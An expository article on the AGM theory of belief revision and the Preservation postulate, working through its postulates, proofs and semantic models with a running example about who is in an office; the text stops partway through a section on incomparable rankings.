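# The AGM Theory of Belief Revision and the Preservation Principle

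## What is the AGM theory a theory of?

The AGM theory is the standard formal account of how a rational person changes beliefs on learning something new. It is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published *On the logic of theory change* in 1985. If the new information is consistent with what the person already believes, then under the theory the person adds it, draws the consequences and gives up nothing. The requirement to give up nothing in this case is called Preservation, and philosophers disagree about whether rationality demands it. If the new information contradicts the person's beliefs, the person has to give up at least one of them, and most of the theory deals with this case.

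Suppose Nora walks past the office that Greta and Hugo share and sees a light on. Nobody else has a key, so she believes that at least one of them is in. A colleague mentions that Greta is out today. Nora can simply add this to her beliefs, and it follows that Hugo is in, so she believes that too. A minute later Hugo phones from home. Nora cannot simply add this, because her beliefs imply that he is in the office. She can deduce that at least one of her beliefs is false, but not which one. Somebody may have left the light on, or the colleague may have been wrong about Greta.

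### Belief without degrees

Nora's beliefs here are yes-or-no. *Belief Revision Theory*, Hanti Lin's survey of the field, contrasts two reports about Ann: that she is 95% confident it will rain tomorrow, and that she believes it will. The first report states Ann's credence, a degree of confidence that can take infinitely many values (50%, 50.1%, 50.17%). The second attributes a belief to her, which she either has or lacks. Franz Huber's *Belief Revision I* (2013) describes three positions a person can take on any proposition: believe it, disbelieve it by believing its negation, or suspend judgment. Nora starts out suspending judgment about Greta.

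The theory of degrees of confidence, or credences, is usually called Bayesianism and represents them as probabilities. AGM does not use these numbers, and it does not depend on the substantive claim that a belief is just a high credence, which would make AGM a rough version of Bayesianism.

### Belief sets

AGM represents what a person believes by a set of sentences in a formal language, one that has at least "not", "and", "or" and "if". To say what follows from what, the theory uses a consequence operator, Cn. Given any set of sentences A, Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows logically from A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) lists three conditions on it:

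- Reflexivity: A ⊆ Cn(A). Every sentence follows from a set that contains it.
- Monotony: if A ⊆ B, then Cn(A) ⊆ Cn(B). Extra premises never destroy a consequence.
- Iteration: Cn(A) = Cn(Cn(A)). Drawing the consequences of the consequences yields nothing further.

Cn must also yield every consequence that ordinary truth-functional logic yields. A belief set K is a set that contains all its own consequences, that is, K = Cn(K).

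Monotony concerns what follows from a set of premises, not whether a person will still hold those premises tomorrow. After Hugo's call, Nora stops believing that he is in. This violates no law of logic, because she has changed her premises.

However, a belief set cannot accurately describe what goes on in people's heads, because nobody believes all of the infinitely many consequences of their beliefs. If people did, anyone who believes that Shakespeare wrote *Hamlet* would also have to believe that either Shakespeare or Dickens wrote it, along with endless other disjunctions that nobody has ever considered. Anyone who accepts the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe theorems that no mathematician has yet proved.

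The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed instead that a belief set contains the sentences a person is *committed* to believing. If Nora believes that someone is in and that it isn't Greta, she is committed to believing that Hugo is in, whether or not she has drawn that conclusion. Like most people, she may not believe everything she is committed to believing. So K is larger than the set of beliefs she would report, and closing it under consequence no longer implies that she has deduced everything that follows from her beliefs. On this reading, AGM is a theory of how commitments ought to change.

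A belief revision theory, as Lin describes it, has a formal part, which states constraints on changes of belief, and a normative part, which connects those constraints with rationality. Lin gives a counterexample to the obvious connection, that a person is rational at a given moment only if the change made at that moment meets the constraints. In it, someone believes A, learns B, and for no good reason replaces A with its negation. She remembers this mistake when she later learns C, which is compatible with everything she currently believes. A rule based only on her current beliefs and the new information would have her keep the negation of A, but the sensible course is to undo the mistake and believe A, B and C.

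Lin argues that this problem affects every formal constraint in the literature, because a formal constraint concerns only the logical relations between beliefs and new information, not what the beliefs are about, even when they are about the person's own past errors. Most of the literature therefore makes claims about perfect rationality, namely that a perfectly rational person has never broken the constraints and never would. Lin calls this a debt, because someone still has to explain how a standard for perfectly rational people applies to people who have made mistakes.

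### Three ways to change a belief set

AGM has three operations, each of which takes a belief set and a sentence and returns a new belief set. The framework represents time only as the before and after of an operation.

*Expansion* adds a sentence p and removes nothing. The result is K+p = Cn(K ∪ {p}), the smallest belief set that contains both K and p. Nora expands her beliefs in this way when she hears that Greta is out.

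*Contraction* removes p without putting anything in its place. The result, K÷p, is a part of K that does not contain p. Crossing out one sentence is rarely enough. If Nora wants to stop believing that Hugo is in, but keeps "at least one of them is in" and "Greta is out", then the sentence she crossed out comes straight back as a consequence. One of the other two has to go as well, and she has to choose. (No contraction can remove a logical truth, which follows from any set at all.)

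*Revision* adds p to K and removes whatever must go to keep the result consistent. The revised set is written K*p. If K does not contain the negation ¬p, then p is compatible with K and consistency requires no removals. If K does contain ¬p, expansion would give Nora contradictory beliefs. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so K+p would contain every sentence of the language. Because this is the only inconsistent belief set, she would end up with it whatever else she had believed, and it would not preserve any distinction between what she used to believe and what she did not.

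Levi's work supplied a way of building revision out of the other two operations:

K*p = (K÷¬p)+p

The Levi identity defines revision in terms of contraction. To revise K by p, one first contracts K by ¬p and then adds p. According to Huber, this makes the hard problem of revision easy by leaving all the difficulty in contraction. William Harper gave a formula that instead defines contraction in terms of revision. Contracting K by p keeps just those beliefs in K that would survive learning that p is false: K÷p = K ∩ (K*¬p).

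Neither formula determines which beliefs are given up, and neither does K alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob. Abe believes that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy, and believes separately that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Bob believes that the party will support the subsidy and that Smith will vote for it if and only if the party does. Their beliefs have the same logical consequences on these two questions, so to that extent they have the same belief set. Then both learn that the party will not support the subsidy. Abe still expects Smith to vote for it, while Bob now expects her not to. They differ in which beliefs they give priority, so AGM has to add such priorities to the belief set before it can determine a revision.

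### Beliefs as open possibilities

The same theory can be stated in terms of possible worlds. A possible world here is a complete and consistent description, which makes every sentence of the language either true or false. If the language has two atomic sentences, "Greta is in" and "Hugo is in", there are four worlds. A belief set leaves some of these worlds open and rules out the rest. A person believes exactly the sentences that are true in every open world.

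| World | Greta | Hugo | Open when Nora sees the light? | Open after she hears that Greta is out? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | in | in | yes | no |
| w2 | in | out | yes | no |
| w3 | out | in | yes | yes |
| w4 | out | out | no | no |

At first Nora leaves w1, w2 and w3 open. "At least one of them is in" holds in all three, so she believes it. "Hugo is in" fails in w2, so she does not believe that yet. The colleague's remark is false in w1 and w2, so Nora rules them out. "Hugo is in" holds in w3, the only one left, so she now believes it.

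Believing more means leaving fewer worlds open. Someone who leaves all four open believes only logical truths. Someone who leaves only one open has a view on every question the language can express. Someone who leaves none open has the inconsistent belief set. In any language with finitely many atomic sentences, belief sets and sets of worlds correspond one to one. Four worlds form sixteen sets, counting the empty one, so there are sixteen belief sets. If [K] is the set of worlds that K leaves open and [p] is the set of worlds where p is true, then the expansion K+p leaves open the worlds in both [K] and [p].

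Contraction reopens worlds. For Nora to stop believing that Hugo is in, she has to let back in at least one world where he is out, and that means w2, w4 or both. Hugo's phone call then closes w3. There are three places she could end up:

- With w4 alone open, she still trusts the colleague about Greta and concludes that somebody left the light on.
- With w2 alone open, she still thinks that someone is in, and concludes that it must be Greta.
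- With both open, she believes that Hugo is out and has no opinion about Greta.

All three are consistent and contain the news. The usual way to choose in AGM is by a plausibility order, which ranks the worlds from more to less plausible. Nora settles on the most plausible worlds in which Hugo is out. If she finds a forgotten light more likely than a misinformed colleague, she settles on w4.

### Where the theory came from

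Levi and Harper did the work behind their two formulas in the 1970s. Levi posed many of the problems the field has worked on since and provided much of its formal framework.

Another source was the law. Alchourrón was a legal philosopher and logician in Buenos Aires who was interested in derogation, the repeal of a norm. Suppose a city wants to repeal the rule that cyclists pay a bridge toll, but its code also provides that all vehicles pay the toll and that bicycles are vehicles. Deleting the rule about cyclists achieves nothing, because the rest of the code still implies it. The council must also delete something else, and it may have several options. Nora faces the same problem when she contracts a belief. Alchourrón and Makinson wrote about the legal problem in 1981, using orderings of the regulations to determine which to remove. Makinson notes in *David Makinson*, an annotated list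 of publications, that the paper was a study in the logic of norms but "provided the initial ideas" for the work on belief.

In a 1982 paper, the two studied contractions that remove as little as possible. The idea is appealing but gives bad results for revision. Such a contraction reopens exactly one world. When the news contradicts what a person believes, revision then leaves only that world open, so she ends up with a settled opinion on everything, however little she believed before. Nora's third outcome, in which she has no opinion about Greta, would be impossible.

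Gärdenfors, a Swedish philosopher, had meanwhile come to belief change through conditional sentences. On one natural view, a person should accept "if p, then q" when revising her beliefs by p would lead her to believe q. This view requires an account of revision. Gärdenfors wrote down postulates, general conditions that any rational contraction or revision should meet, without saying how to carry one out.

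The joint paper of 1985 combined the two lines of work. Alchourrón and colleagues moved from the maximal contractions of 1982 to a broader class, which can keep what several of the best candidate contractions have in common. They proved that the contractions in this class are exactly those that satisfy a set of postulates.

Computer scientists had run into the same problem independently, because a database or a reasoning program also has to cope with input that contradicts what it has stored. Jon Doyle's truth maintenance system of 1979 recorded which assumptions each conclusion rested on, so that a program could withdraw a conclusion once it had lost its support. By 1980 there was enough such work for Doyle and Philip London to publish a classified bibliography, which Almeida and Casals (2026), in *From Doyle to AGM*, treat as the earliest comprehensive survey of belief revision. In 1983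 Ronald Fagin, Jeffrey Ullman and Moshe Vardi proposed giving the sentences in a database different priorities, so that an update would remove the less important ones first. These systems ran on real machines, but according to Almeida and Casals they lacked a systematic theory for judging whether their changes were rational. The postulates of 1985 offered one that applies to any change of belief, however a person or a program carries it out.

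## What does AGM require when new information fits existing beliefs?

AGM has eight postulates for revision, which come from Gärdenfors. Six are basic, and two supplementary ones concern new information that is a conjunction. When new information is compatible with what a person believes, the postulates determine exactly what she should believe next, and she doesn't need to rank her beliefs. They usually allow several answers when the information contradicts her beliefs.

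### The six basic postulates

As before, K*p is the revision of K by p, and K+p is the expansion.

- Closure: K*p = Cn(K*p). The revised beliefs include all their own consequences.
- Success: p ∈ K*p. The person believes the news.
- Inclusion: K*p ⊆ K+p. She believes nothing that doesn't follow from her old beliefs together with the news.
- Vacuity: if ¬p ∉ K, then K*p = K+p. If the news is compatible with her beliefs, she simply expands.
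- Consistency: if p is consistent, then K*p is consistent. She ends up with contradictory beliefs only if the news is itself a contradiction.
- Extensionality: if p and q are logically equivalent, then K*p = K*q. The wording of the news makes no difference.

Inclusion limits new beliefs only when the new information is consistent with the existing ones. If p contradicts K, then K+p contains every sentence of the language, so any belief set is a subset of it.

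Closure and Consistency are requirements on a set of beliefs at any time. Shear and Fitelson (2018), in *Two Approaches to Belief Revision*, argue that AGM must therefore assume that a person's starting beliefs meet them too. Suppose someone believes P and believes Q, but does not believe "P and Q". She then learns a tautology, such as that it is either raining or not raining. By Closure she must now believe the conjunction, although a tautology gives her no reason to believe anything about the world. Similarly, if her starting beliefs are inconsistent, Consistency requires her to drop some of them when she learns the tautology. So from here on K is both closed and consistent.

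According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Success is the most controversial of the six postulates. A person may find some claims so implausible that no report would convince her, but Success requires her to accept them anyway. In 1997 Makinson proposed an alternative, screened revision, in which a person protects a core of her beliefs and rejects any news that contradicts it. News that is compatible with all her beliefs is also compatible with the core, so she accepts it without removing any beliefs, as in AGM.

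### Preservation and Vacuity

Anyone who compares two presentations of AGM is likely to find different names and numbers, and the fourth postulate varies the most. It comes in three versions, each of which applies only when ¬p ∉ K:

- K*p = K+p. This is Vacuity in the Stanford Encyclopedia's main entry, and Lin calls it Accretion.
- K+p ⊆ K*p. *Belief Revision in a Nutshell* (2024) uses the name Vacuity for this half of the equation. It is also the fourth postulate in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *AGM Postulates*, a supplement to another entry.
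- K ⊆ K*p. This is Preservation, which both Huber and Shear and Fitelson list fourth. Levi, in *Iteration of Conditionals and the Ramsey Test*, a reply to Gärdenfors, discusses it as the "preservation criterion".

Most of the other differences don't affect the content. For instance, Huber calls Extensionality "Congruence" and puts it before Consistency. However, the fifth postulate in *AGM Postulates* permits K*p to be inconsistent whenever K was, so a person who starts with contradictory beliefs may keep them. Under the Consistency postulate as stated here, her beliefs must become consistent as soon as she learns anything consistent.

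The three versions of the fourth postulate are equivalent given the other postulates. The longest step in the proof derives Vacuity from Preservation, assuming Closure, Success and Inclusion, and that p is compatible with K.

1. By Preservation, K ⊆ K*p. By Success, p ∈ K*p. So K*p contains the whole of K ∪ {p}.
2. Extra premises never destroy a consequence, so Cn(K ∪ {p}) ⊆ Cn(K*p).
3. The left-hand side is K+p by definition. The right-hand side is K*p by Closure. So K+p ⊆ K*p.
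4. By Inclusion, K*p ⊆ K+p. The two sets are therefore equal, which is Vacuity.

The way back is short. K is part of K+p, so if K*p = K+p, then K is part of K*p.

Shear and Fitelson describe Preservation as a lower bound on the revised beliefs and Inclusion as an upper bound. When the new information is compatible with the existing beliefs, the two bounds are the same, but they rule out different mistakes. Preservation rules out giving up a belief that the new information did not contradict, and Inclusion rules out adding a conclusion that the old beliefs and the new information don't together support. A critic of AGM can reject either bound and keep the other.

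### Nora's two discoveries

Both bounds can be stated in terms of possible worlds, where a world is open if the person's beliefs don't rule it out. Giving up a belief reopens at least one world, so Preservation means that compatible news never reopens a world the person had ruled out. Inclusion means that revision never rules out an open world in which the news is true. Success requires revision to rule out every world in which the news is false.

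In Nora's four worlds, Greta and Hugo are both in (w1), only Greta is in (w2), only Hugo is in (w3), or neither is in (w4). Nora has w1, w2 and w3 open just before she hears that Greta is out, and she has only w3 open just before Hugo phones from home. The table starts with all sixteen belief sets, applies the postulates one at a time, and lists the sets of open worlds that remain.

| Postulate applied | "Greta is out" | "Hugo is out" |
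|---|---|---|
| Closure | all sixteen sets | all sixteen sets |
| Success | {w3}, {w4}, {w3, w4}, the empty set | {w2}, {w4}, {w2, w4}, the empty set |
| Consistency | {w3}, {w4}, {w3, w4} | {w2}, {w4}, {w2, w4} |
| Inclusion | {w3}, {w3, w4} | {w2}, {w4}, {w2, w4} |
| Preservation | {w3} | {w2}, {w4}, {w2, w4} |

(Extensionality compares revisions by two different sentences, so it removes nothing here.)

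If Nora left only w4 open after the colleague's remark about Greta, she would conclude that nobody is in and somebody left the light on. That contradicts "at least one of them is in" and "Greta is out", so it doesn't follow from them, and Inclusion excludes it. If she left both w3 and w4 open, she would believe that Greta is out and no longer have an opinion about whether anybody is in. Someone might react this way if hearing about Greta made her wonder about the light. This reaction satisfies every basic postulate except Preservation (or Vacuity, which implies it), so anyone who thinks Nora could rationally react this way disagrees with Preservation in particular.

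The last two rows have no effect after Hugo's call because his news contradicts K. Inclusion then places no limit on the result, and Preservation applies only to compatible news. So the basic postulates allow all three outcomes, and Nora needs her plausibility order to choose among them.

*Belief Revision* (Gärdenfors, 1992) opens with a larger choice of the same kind. A database contains four entries: all European swans are white, the bird in the trap is a swan, the bird comes from Sweden, and Sweden is part of Europe. The bird turns out to be black. At least one of the four entries must be given up, and giving up any one of them satisfies the basic postulates.

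### Five consequences

Vacuity combines several claims in one equation. *Belief Revision from Probability* (Goodman and Salow 2023) separates out five of them, so that we can ask whether a rational person must obey each one. Two concern compatible news. The other three concern expected news, the special case of compatible news in which the person already believed what she now learns.

| Consequence | Condition | Requirement |
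|---|---|---|
| No loss on compatible news | ¬p ∉ K | K ⊆ K*p |
| No reversal on compatible news | ¬p ∉ K | if q ∈ K, then ¬q ∉ K*p |
| No gain on expected news | p ∈ K | K*p ⊆ K |
| No loss on expected news | p ∈ K | K ⊆ K*p |
| No reversal on expected news | p ∈ K | if q ∈ K, then ¬q ∉ K*p |

Someone loses a belief when they stop holding it, perhaps with no opinion in its place, and reverses it when they start believing its negation. The table has no row for "no gain on compatible news" because such a requirement would be absurd. For example, when Nora hears that Greta is out, she rightly comes to believe that Hugo is in.

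The first consequence is Preservation itself, and the second follows from it. Suppose Nora believed q, and after some compatible news p she believes ¬q. By Preservation she still believes q, so her new beliefs, K*p, are inconsistent. But p is consistent, since it is compatible with K, so AGM requires K*p to be consistent too.

For the other three, suppose that p is already in K. Since K is consistent, it doesn't contain ¬p, so p is compatible with K. The results for compatible news therefore apply, which gives no loss and no reversal. Adding p to K changes nothing, so K+p = K. By Inclusion, K*p ⊆ K, which gives no gain. No loss and no gain together imply that K*p = K, so expected news leaves a person's beliefs exactly as they were. If Nora believes that Hugo is in and then hears his voice through the door, nothing in her belief set should change. The limiting case is a tautology, which every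 belief set contains and which should therefore never change anybody's beliefs.

The five consequences are not independent of one another:

- No loss on compatible news implies no reversal on compatible news and no loss on expected news.
- No reversal on compatible news implies no reversal on expected news.
- No loss on expected news implies no reversal on expected news.
- No gain on expected news implies no reversal on expected news as well. If a person believes q, and her beliefs are consistent, then ¬q would be a new belief.

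No reversal on expected news is the weakest of the five, since each of the others implies it. Shear and Fitelson call it "Very Weak Preservation", and they call no loss on expected news "Weak Preservation".

No gain on expected news follows from Inclusion, without Preservation. Inclusion also gives a second way to derive no reversal on compatible news. If p is compatible with K, then K+p is consistent and contains every old belief q, so it can't contain ¬q. By Inclusion, K*p is a subset of K+p, so it can't contain ¬q either. A theory can therefore give up Preservation, keep Inclusion, and still have three of the five consequences. It no longer guarantees the two that forbid losing beliefs.

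Shear and Fitelson point out that news can give someone something new even if she already believed it. Nora may believe that Hugo is in without being certain. Hearing his voice then gives her something she lacked before, even though the sentence "Hugo is in" was already in her belief set, K. AGM cannot represent this difference, because a sentence is either in K or not. Shear and Fitelson suggest that no loss on expected news may look beyond doubt at first, because learning what she already believes seems to tell Nora nothing new and give her no reason to change her mind. Goodman and Salow, in *Belief revision normalized*, accept only one of the five consequences, no reversal on expected news, as free of exceptions.

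### Learning two things

The two supplementary postulates relate what a person would believe after learning p to what she would believe after learning "p and q", written p ∧ q.

- Superexpansion: K*(p ∧ q) ⊆ (K*p)+q. Whatever she would believe on learning p and q together follows from q and the beliefs she would have on learning p alone.
- Subexpansion: if ¬q ∉ K*p, then (K*p)+q ⊆ K*(p ∧ q). Suppose q is compatible with the beliefs she would have on learning p. Then on learning p and q together, she would believe everything that follows from those beliefs and q.

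Lin combines superexpansion and subexpansion in a single axiom, Super-Accretion, which says that K*(p ∧ q) = (K*p)+q whenever q is compatible with K*p. This axiom is as strong as the original two together. If q is incompatible with K*p, subexpansion doesn't apply, and superexpansion holds automatically because (K*p)+q contains every sentence.

As Shear and Fitelson note, superexpansion generalizes Inclusion and subexpansion generalizes Preservation. The second connection is easier to see in a slightly different form:

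If ¬q ∉ K*p, then K*p ⊆ K*(p ∧ q).

Under Preservation, a person who learns q keeps all her existing beliefs if q is compatible with them. The new formula applies the same rule to the beliefs she would have on learning p. If q is compatible with those beliefs, she would still have all of them on learning both p and q.

Given the basic postulates, this form is equivalent to subexpansion. Subexpansion implies it because K*p is part of (K*p)+q. Conversely, suppose that K*p ⊆ K*(p ∧ q). By Success and Closure, K*(p ∧ q) also contains q. It therefore contains everything that follows from K*p and q together, as subexpansion requires. This argument repeats the derivation of Vacuity, with K*p in place of K.

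The original Preservation principle is the special case where p is a tautology. Learning a tautology leaves K unchanged, and "p and q" is then logically equivalent to q, so the formula reduces to "if ¬q ∉ K, then K ⊆ K*q".

This principle's counterpart in nonmonotonic logic, the study of reasonable conclusions that a further premise can overturn, is called rational monotony. If we apply the principles about expected news to K*p in the same way, the no-gain principle becomes the rule called cut, and the no-loss principle becomes cautious monotony.

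Subexpansion makes a difference when new information contradicts what a person believes. Before Hugo phones, Nora believes that he is in the office alone, so only w3 is open. Suppose that if she learned only that this was false, she would settle on w4 and conclude that somebody had left the light on. Now suppose she instead learns something more specific, that Hugo is out. This leaves w2 and w4, and the six basic postulates allow her to choose w2 and decide that Greta is in. Subexpansion rules this out because "Hugo is out" is compatible with what she would have believed on learning only that he wasn't in the office alone, so she has to keep those beliefs and settle on w4.

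Hans Rott found another way to express what the supplementary postulates add. Given the six basic postulates, both supplementary ones hold exactly when learning "p or q" always has one of three results: the person believes what she would have believed on learning p, what she would have believed on learning q, or only what she would have believed in both cases. In Nora's case, "Hugo is out" is equivalent to "only Greta is in, or nobody is", so the three possible results are the three outcomes of the phone call, with w2 open, w4 open, or both.

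So far p ∧ q has been a single piece of news. Often a person learns p first and q later, which takes two revisions and gives (K*p)*q. AGM's postulates apply to each revision, but in general they don't imply that the result is the same as K*(p ∧ q). They do imply it when each piece of news is compatible with the person's beliefs at the time, meaning that p is compatible with K and q is compatible with K*p.

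1. By Vacuity, K*p = K+p.
2. By Vacuity again, this time applied to the belief set K*p, (K*p)*q = (K*p)+q. Given step 1, this is (K+p)+q, the set of everything that follows from K, p and q together. That set is K+(p ∧ q).
3. The conjunction p ∧ q is compatible with K. If it weren't, K would contain ¬(p ∧ q), and adding p would yield ¬q. But then ¬q would be in K+p, which is K*p, and q is compatible with K*p.
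4. By Vacuity once more, K*(p ∧ q) = K+(p ∧ q). This is the set from step 2, so (K*p)*q = K*(p ∧ q).

The proof extends to any finite number of discoveries, as long as each is compatible with what the person believes when she makes it. She can learn them one at a time or all at once, in any order, and end with the same beliefs, because each discovery only closes the open worlds where it is false. If Nora had started with no opinion about the office, and the colleague had told her that at least one of the two was in and that Greta was out, she would have finished with w3 alone whichever fact she heard first.

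The proof uses only the basic postulates, so they already imply both supplementary postulates when p is compatible with K. The supplementary postulates therefore matter only when p contradicts what the person believed.

The condition that each discovery be compatible when it *arrives* is essential. When Nora has just seen the light, "Greta is out" and "Hugo is out" are each compatible with her beliefs. If she learned both at once, she would have to believe both and would end up with w4. But she hears about Greta first and concludes that Hugo is in, so his news is no longer compatible with her beliefs by the time he phones. The basic postulates then permit her to settle on w2 and stop believing what the colleague told her. Success requires her to believe each piece of news when she receives it, but afterward the basic postulates treat it like any other belief. Later authors added postulates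 on repeated revision to address whether she should give it special protection.

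## Why does every AGM model satisfy Preservation?

The postulates constrain revision but don't provide a method for carrying it out. Several methods exist, including one that works with parts of the belief set, one that ranks possible worlds, and one that ranks sentences. Each method has a step that guarantees Preservation, so anyone who rejects Preservation has to reject that step too.

### Contracting before adding

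Alchourrón and colleagues built revision out of contraction. Suppose a person wants to stop believing p. A *remainder* is a part of K that doesn't imply p and is as large as possible, so that putting back any other belief from K would bring p back too. K⊥p is the set of all these remainders. A *selection function*, γ, picks the remainders most worth keeping, and it has to pick at least one if there are any. The person then keeps the beliefs that all the selected remainders have in common:

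K÷p = ⋂γ(K⊥p)

This is called partial meet contraction, where "meet" means intersection. If p is a logical truth, there are no remainders, and by convention K stays the same.

Take Nora just before Hugo phones. She believes that Greta is out and Hugo is in, so only w3 is open. To stop believing that Hugo is in, she has to reopen a world where he is out. A remainder reopens exactly one such world, so there are two remainders:

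- Reopening w2 leaves w2 and w3 open. She still believes that exactly one of them is in, but not that Greta is out.
- Reopening w4 leaves w3 and w4 open. She still believes that Greta is out, but not that anybody is in.

If γ selects both remainders, she keeps only what they share, namely that Greta and Hugo aren't both in. She then applies the Levi identity, K*p = (K÷¬p)+p, by adding the news that Hugo is out, which closes w3. She ends up with w2, w4, or both open, depending on what γ selected.

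When the colleague tells Nora that Greta is out, Nora has w1, w2 and w3 open and has to remove "Greta is in". But she doesn't believe it, because Greta is out in w3. The largest part of K that doesn't imply "Greta is in" is therefore K itself. K is the only remainder, so γ has to select it, and the contraction changes nothing.

The same argument works for any compatible news p:

1. Since p is compatible with K, K doesn't contain ¬p. K contains all its own consequences, so it doesn't imply ¬p either.
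2. No part of K is larger than K, so K is the only remainder: K⊥¬p = {K}.
3. The selection function has to pick at least one remainder, so it picks K. Hence K÷¬p = K.
4. By the Levi identity, K*p = K+p, which contains every belief in K.

Preservation holds however bad the selection function is. *Full meet contraction*, for example, always selects every remainder, so it reopens every world where the unwanted belief is false. When news contradicts a belief, revision based on full meet contraction keeps only the news and its logical consequences. Someone who expected her train to run and learns that it isn't running would no longer have a view about which city she was in. Yet she satisfies Preservation, because she never loses a belief when the news is compatible with what she already believes. The argument also doesn't use Recovery, the disputed postulate that a person who contracts by p and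 then adds p back regains all her old beliefs.

The result depends on the Levi identity, under which a person who learns p removes beliefs only to get rid of ¬p. If she didn't already believe ¬p, she removes nothing. A critic who thinks that news can undermine a belief without contradicting it will reject either the identity or the rule that contracting by something one doesn't believe changes nothing. Deriving Preservation from both shows what the critic has to deny, but it gives the critic no new reason to accept Preservation.

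### Spheres of worlds

In 1988 Adam Grove put the theory in terms of possible worlds. The philosopher David Lewis had analyzed counterfactual conditionals with nested spheres of worlds around a single world, and Grove centered his spheres on the whole set of worlds that a person leaves open. Huber lists four conditions on such a system:

- Of any two spheres, one contains the other.
- The innermost sphere is [K], the set of worlds that K leaves open.
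- The outermost sphere contains every world.
- If any sphere contains a world where p is true, there is a smallest sphere that does. (With finitely many worlds this is automatic.)

To revise by p, the person finds the smallest sphere that contains a world where p is true. She then leaves open exactly the worlds in that sphere where p is true.

Suppose Nora thinks it more likely that someone forgot to turn off a light than that a colleague was misinformed. Just before Hugo phones, her innermost sphere is {w3}, the next is {w3, w4}, and the last contains all four worlds. Hugo's news is false in w3, so she moves out to the next sphere, where it is true only in w4. She concludes that nobody is in.

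If p is compatible with the agent's beliefs, the innermost sphere, [K], already contains a world where p is true. No sphere is smaller, so the revised beliefs leave open exactly the worlds in both [K] and [p], as expansion does. The arrangement of the outer spheres doesn't affect the result.

*On An Error In Grove's Proof* points out a mistake in Grove's proof that spheres satisfy the postulates, and gives two ways to repair it. The argument for compatible news is short enough to check directly, and relies only on [K] being the innermost sphere.

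### Entrenchment of sentences

Gärdenfors and Makinson ranked sentences instead of worlds. A belief is more *entrenched* than another if the person is less willing to give it up. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gärdenfors's basic idea was that people should give up the beliefs with the least explanatory power and informational value, so they should usually give up a belief about a single fact before a law of nature.

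Write q < r for "q is less entrenched than r". Huber gives this formula for revision:

K*p = Cn({q : ¬p < q} ∪ {p})

The person keeps every sentence that is more entrenched than the negation of the news, adds the news, and draws the consequences.

Preservation comes from Minimality, one of the postulates for entrenchment. It says that if K is consistent, the sentences outside K are exactly the least entrenched ones. When p is compatible with K, ¬p is outside K and so is among the least entrenched sentences. Every belief in K is more entrenched than ¬p, so the agent keeps them all. Nothing outside K is more entrenched than ¬p, so the agent adds only p and what follows from it together with K, and the result is K+p.

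The spheres give an entrenchment ordering, in which a sentence is more entrenched the further out Nora has to go to find a world where it is false. Before Hugo phones, "Greta is out" is true throughout her second sphere, {w3, w4}, so it is more entrenched than "Hugo is in" and "at least one of them is in", which are both false in w4. When she learns that Hugo is out, she has to drop everything no more entrenched than "Hugo is in", including her belief that at least one of them is in. She keeps "Greta is out" and again settles on w4.

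### Which postulates each method matches

A *representation theorem* shows that every revision a method produces satisfies a set of postulates, and that the method can produce every revision that satisfies them. Alchourrón and colleagues proved such theorems for partial meet contraction. Grove proved one for spheres, and the theorem for entrenchment follows from the work of Gärdenfors and Makinson.

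| Method | Postulates it matches |
|---|---|
| Partial meet revision with any selection function | the six basic ones |
| Partial meet revision with a selection function based on a transitive relation | all eight |
| Revision by spheres | all eight |
| Revision by entrenchment | all eight |

A selection function with no further restrictions can produce the pattern that subexpansion forbids, in which Nora settles on w4 when she learns merely that Hugo isn't in the office alone, but on w2 when she learns that he is out. She selects only w4's remainder from the larger group and only w2's from the smaller one, although w4's is still available. She can't do this if she compares remainders by a single relation and always selects those at least as good as every other candidate. If w4's remainder was her only selection from the larger group, she has to include it when she chooses from the smaller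 one, and if the relation is also transitive, she has to select it alone. With a transitive relation, her revisions satisfy superexpansion and subexpansion as well.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, partial meet revision requires a person to expand K when the news is consistent with K, and when the news contradicts K, it lets her leave open any nonempty set of worlds where the news is true.

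The second half of the theorem for spheres implies that anyone who obeys all eight postulates changes her beliefs as though she ranked worlds by plausibility, whether or not she ever thinks about worlds. Some feature of the ranking must therefore correspond to Preservation.

### Every open world above every ruled-out world

Spheres rank worlds, since one world ranks above another if some sphere contains the first but not the second. The computer scientists Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon restated the theory in terms of this ranking, for languages with finitely many atomic sentences. They used a single sentence, k, to represent everything the person believes. Vacuity then becomes the second of their postulates as listed in *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021): if k ∧ p is consistent, revising k by p gives a result equivalent to k ∧ p.

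Katsuno and Mendelzon called a ranking *faithful* if it fits the person's beliefs. Delgrande, Peppas and Woltran, in *General Belief Revision*, define a faithful ranking by these conditions, for consistent K:

- Transitivity: if u ranks at least as high as v, and v at least as high as w, then u ranks at least as high as w.
- Comparability: of any two worlds, one ranks at least as high as the other. They may tie.
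- The top-ranked worlds are exactly the worlds that K leaves open.

To revise by p, the person leaves open only the highest-ranked worlds where p is true. In *Constructive Modelings for Theory Change*, Peppas and Williams (1995) proved that such rankings match all eight postulates even for first-order logic, which can express "every" and "some".

Under these conditions, every open world ranks strictly above every world the person has ruled out. Let v be an open world and w a world the person has ruled out. Since w isn't at the top, some world u ranks strictly above w. Since v is at the top and comparable with u, v ranks at least as high as u. By transitivity, v ranks strictly above w.

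Preservation follows from this alone. Suppose that p is compatible with K.

1. K doesn't contain ¬p, so p is true in at least one open world. Call it v.
2. Let w be any ruled-out world where p is true. Since v ranks strictly above w, w isn't among the highest-ranked worlds where p is true.
3. So all of the highest-ranked worlds where p is true were already open.
4. Every belief in K is true in all the open worlds, and therefore in all of these. So K*p contains every belief in K.

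Inclusion instead requires that no world rank above an open one. Then every open world where p is true is among the highest-ranked worlds where p is true, so revision doesn't rule it out. Peppas and Williams get both results from the condition that the top worlds are exactly the open ones.

The proof of Preservation only needs open worlds to rank above ruled-out ones. It doesn't compare ruled-out worlds with each other or use transitivity. Comparability and transitivity matter here only because they guarantee that ranking, and a theory could assume it directly instead.

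### How a belief gets lost

Suppose a person ranks three worlds, a, b and c, with a above c and b comparable with neither. (Whether anyone's evidence could lead to such a ranking is a separate question.) When some worlds are incomparable, the best ones are those that no other world ranks above, which here are a and b. The person leaves both open, so she believes "not c", the sentence that is false in c and true in a and b.

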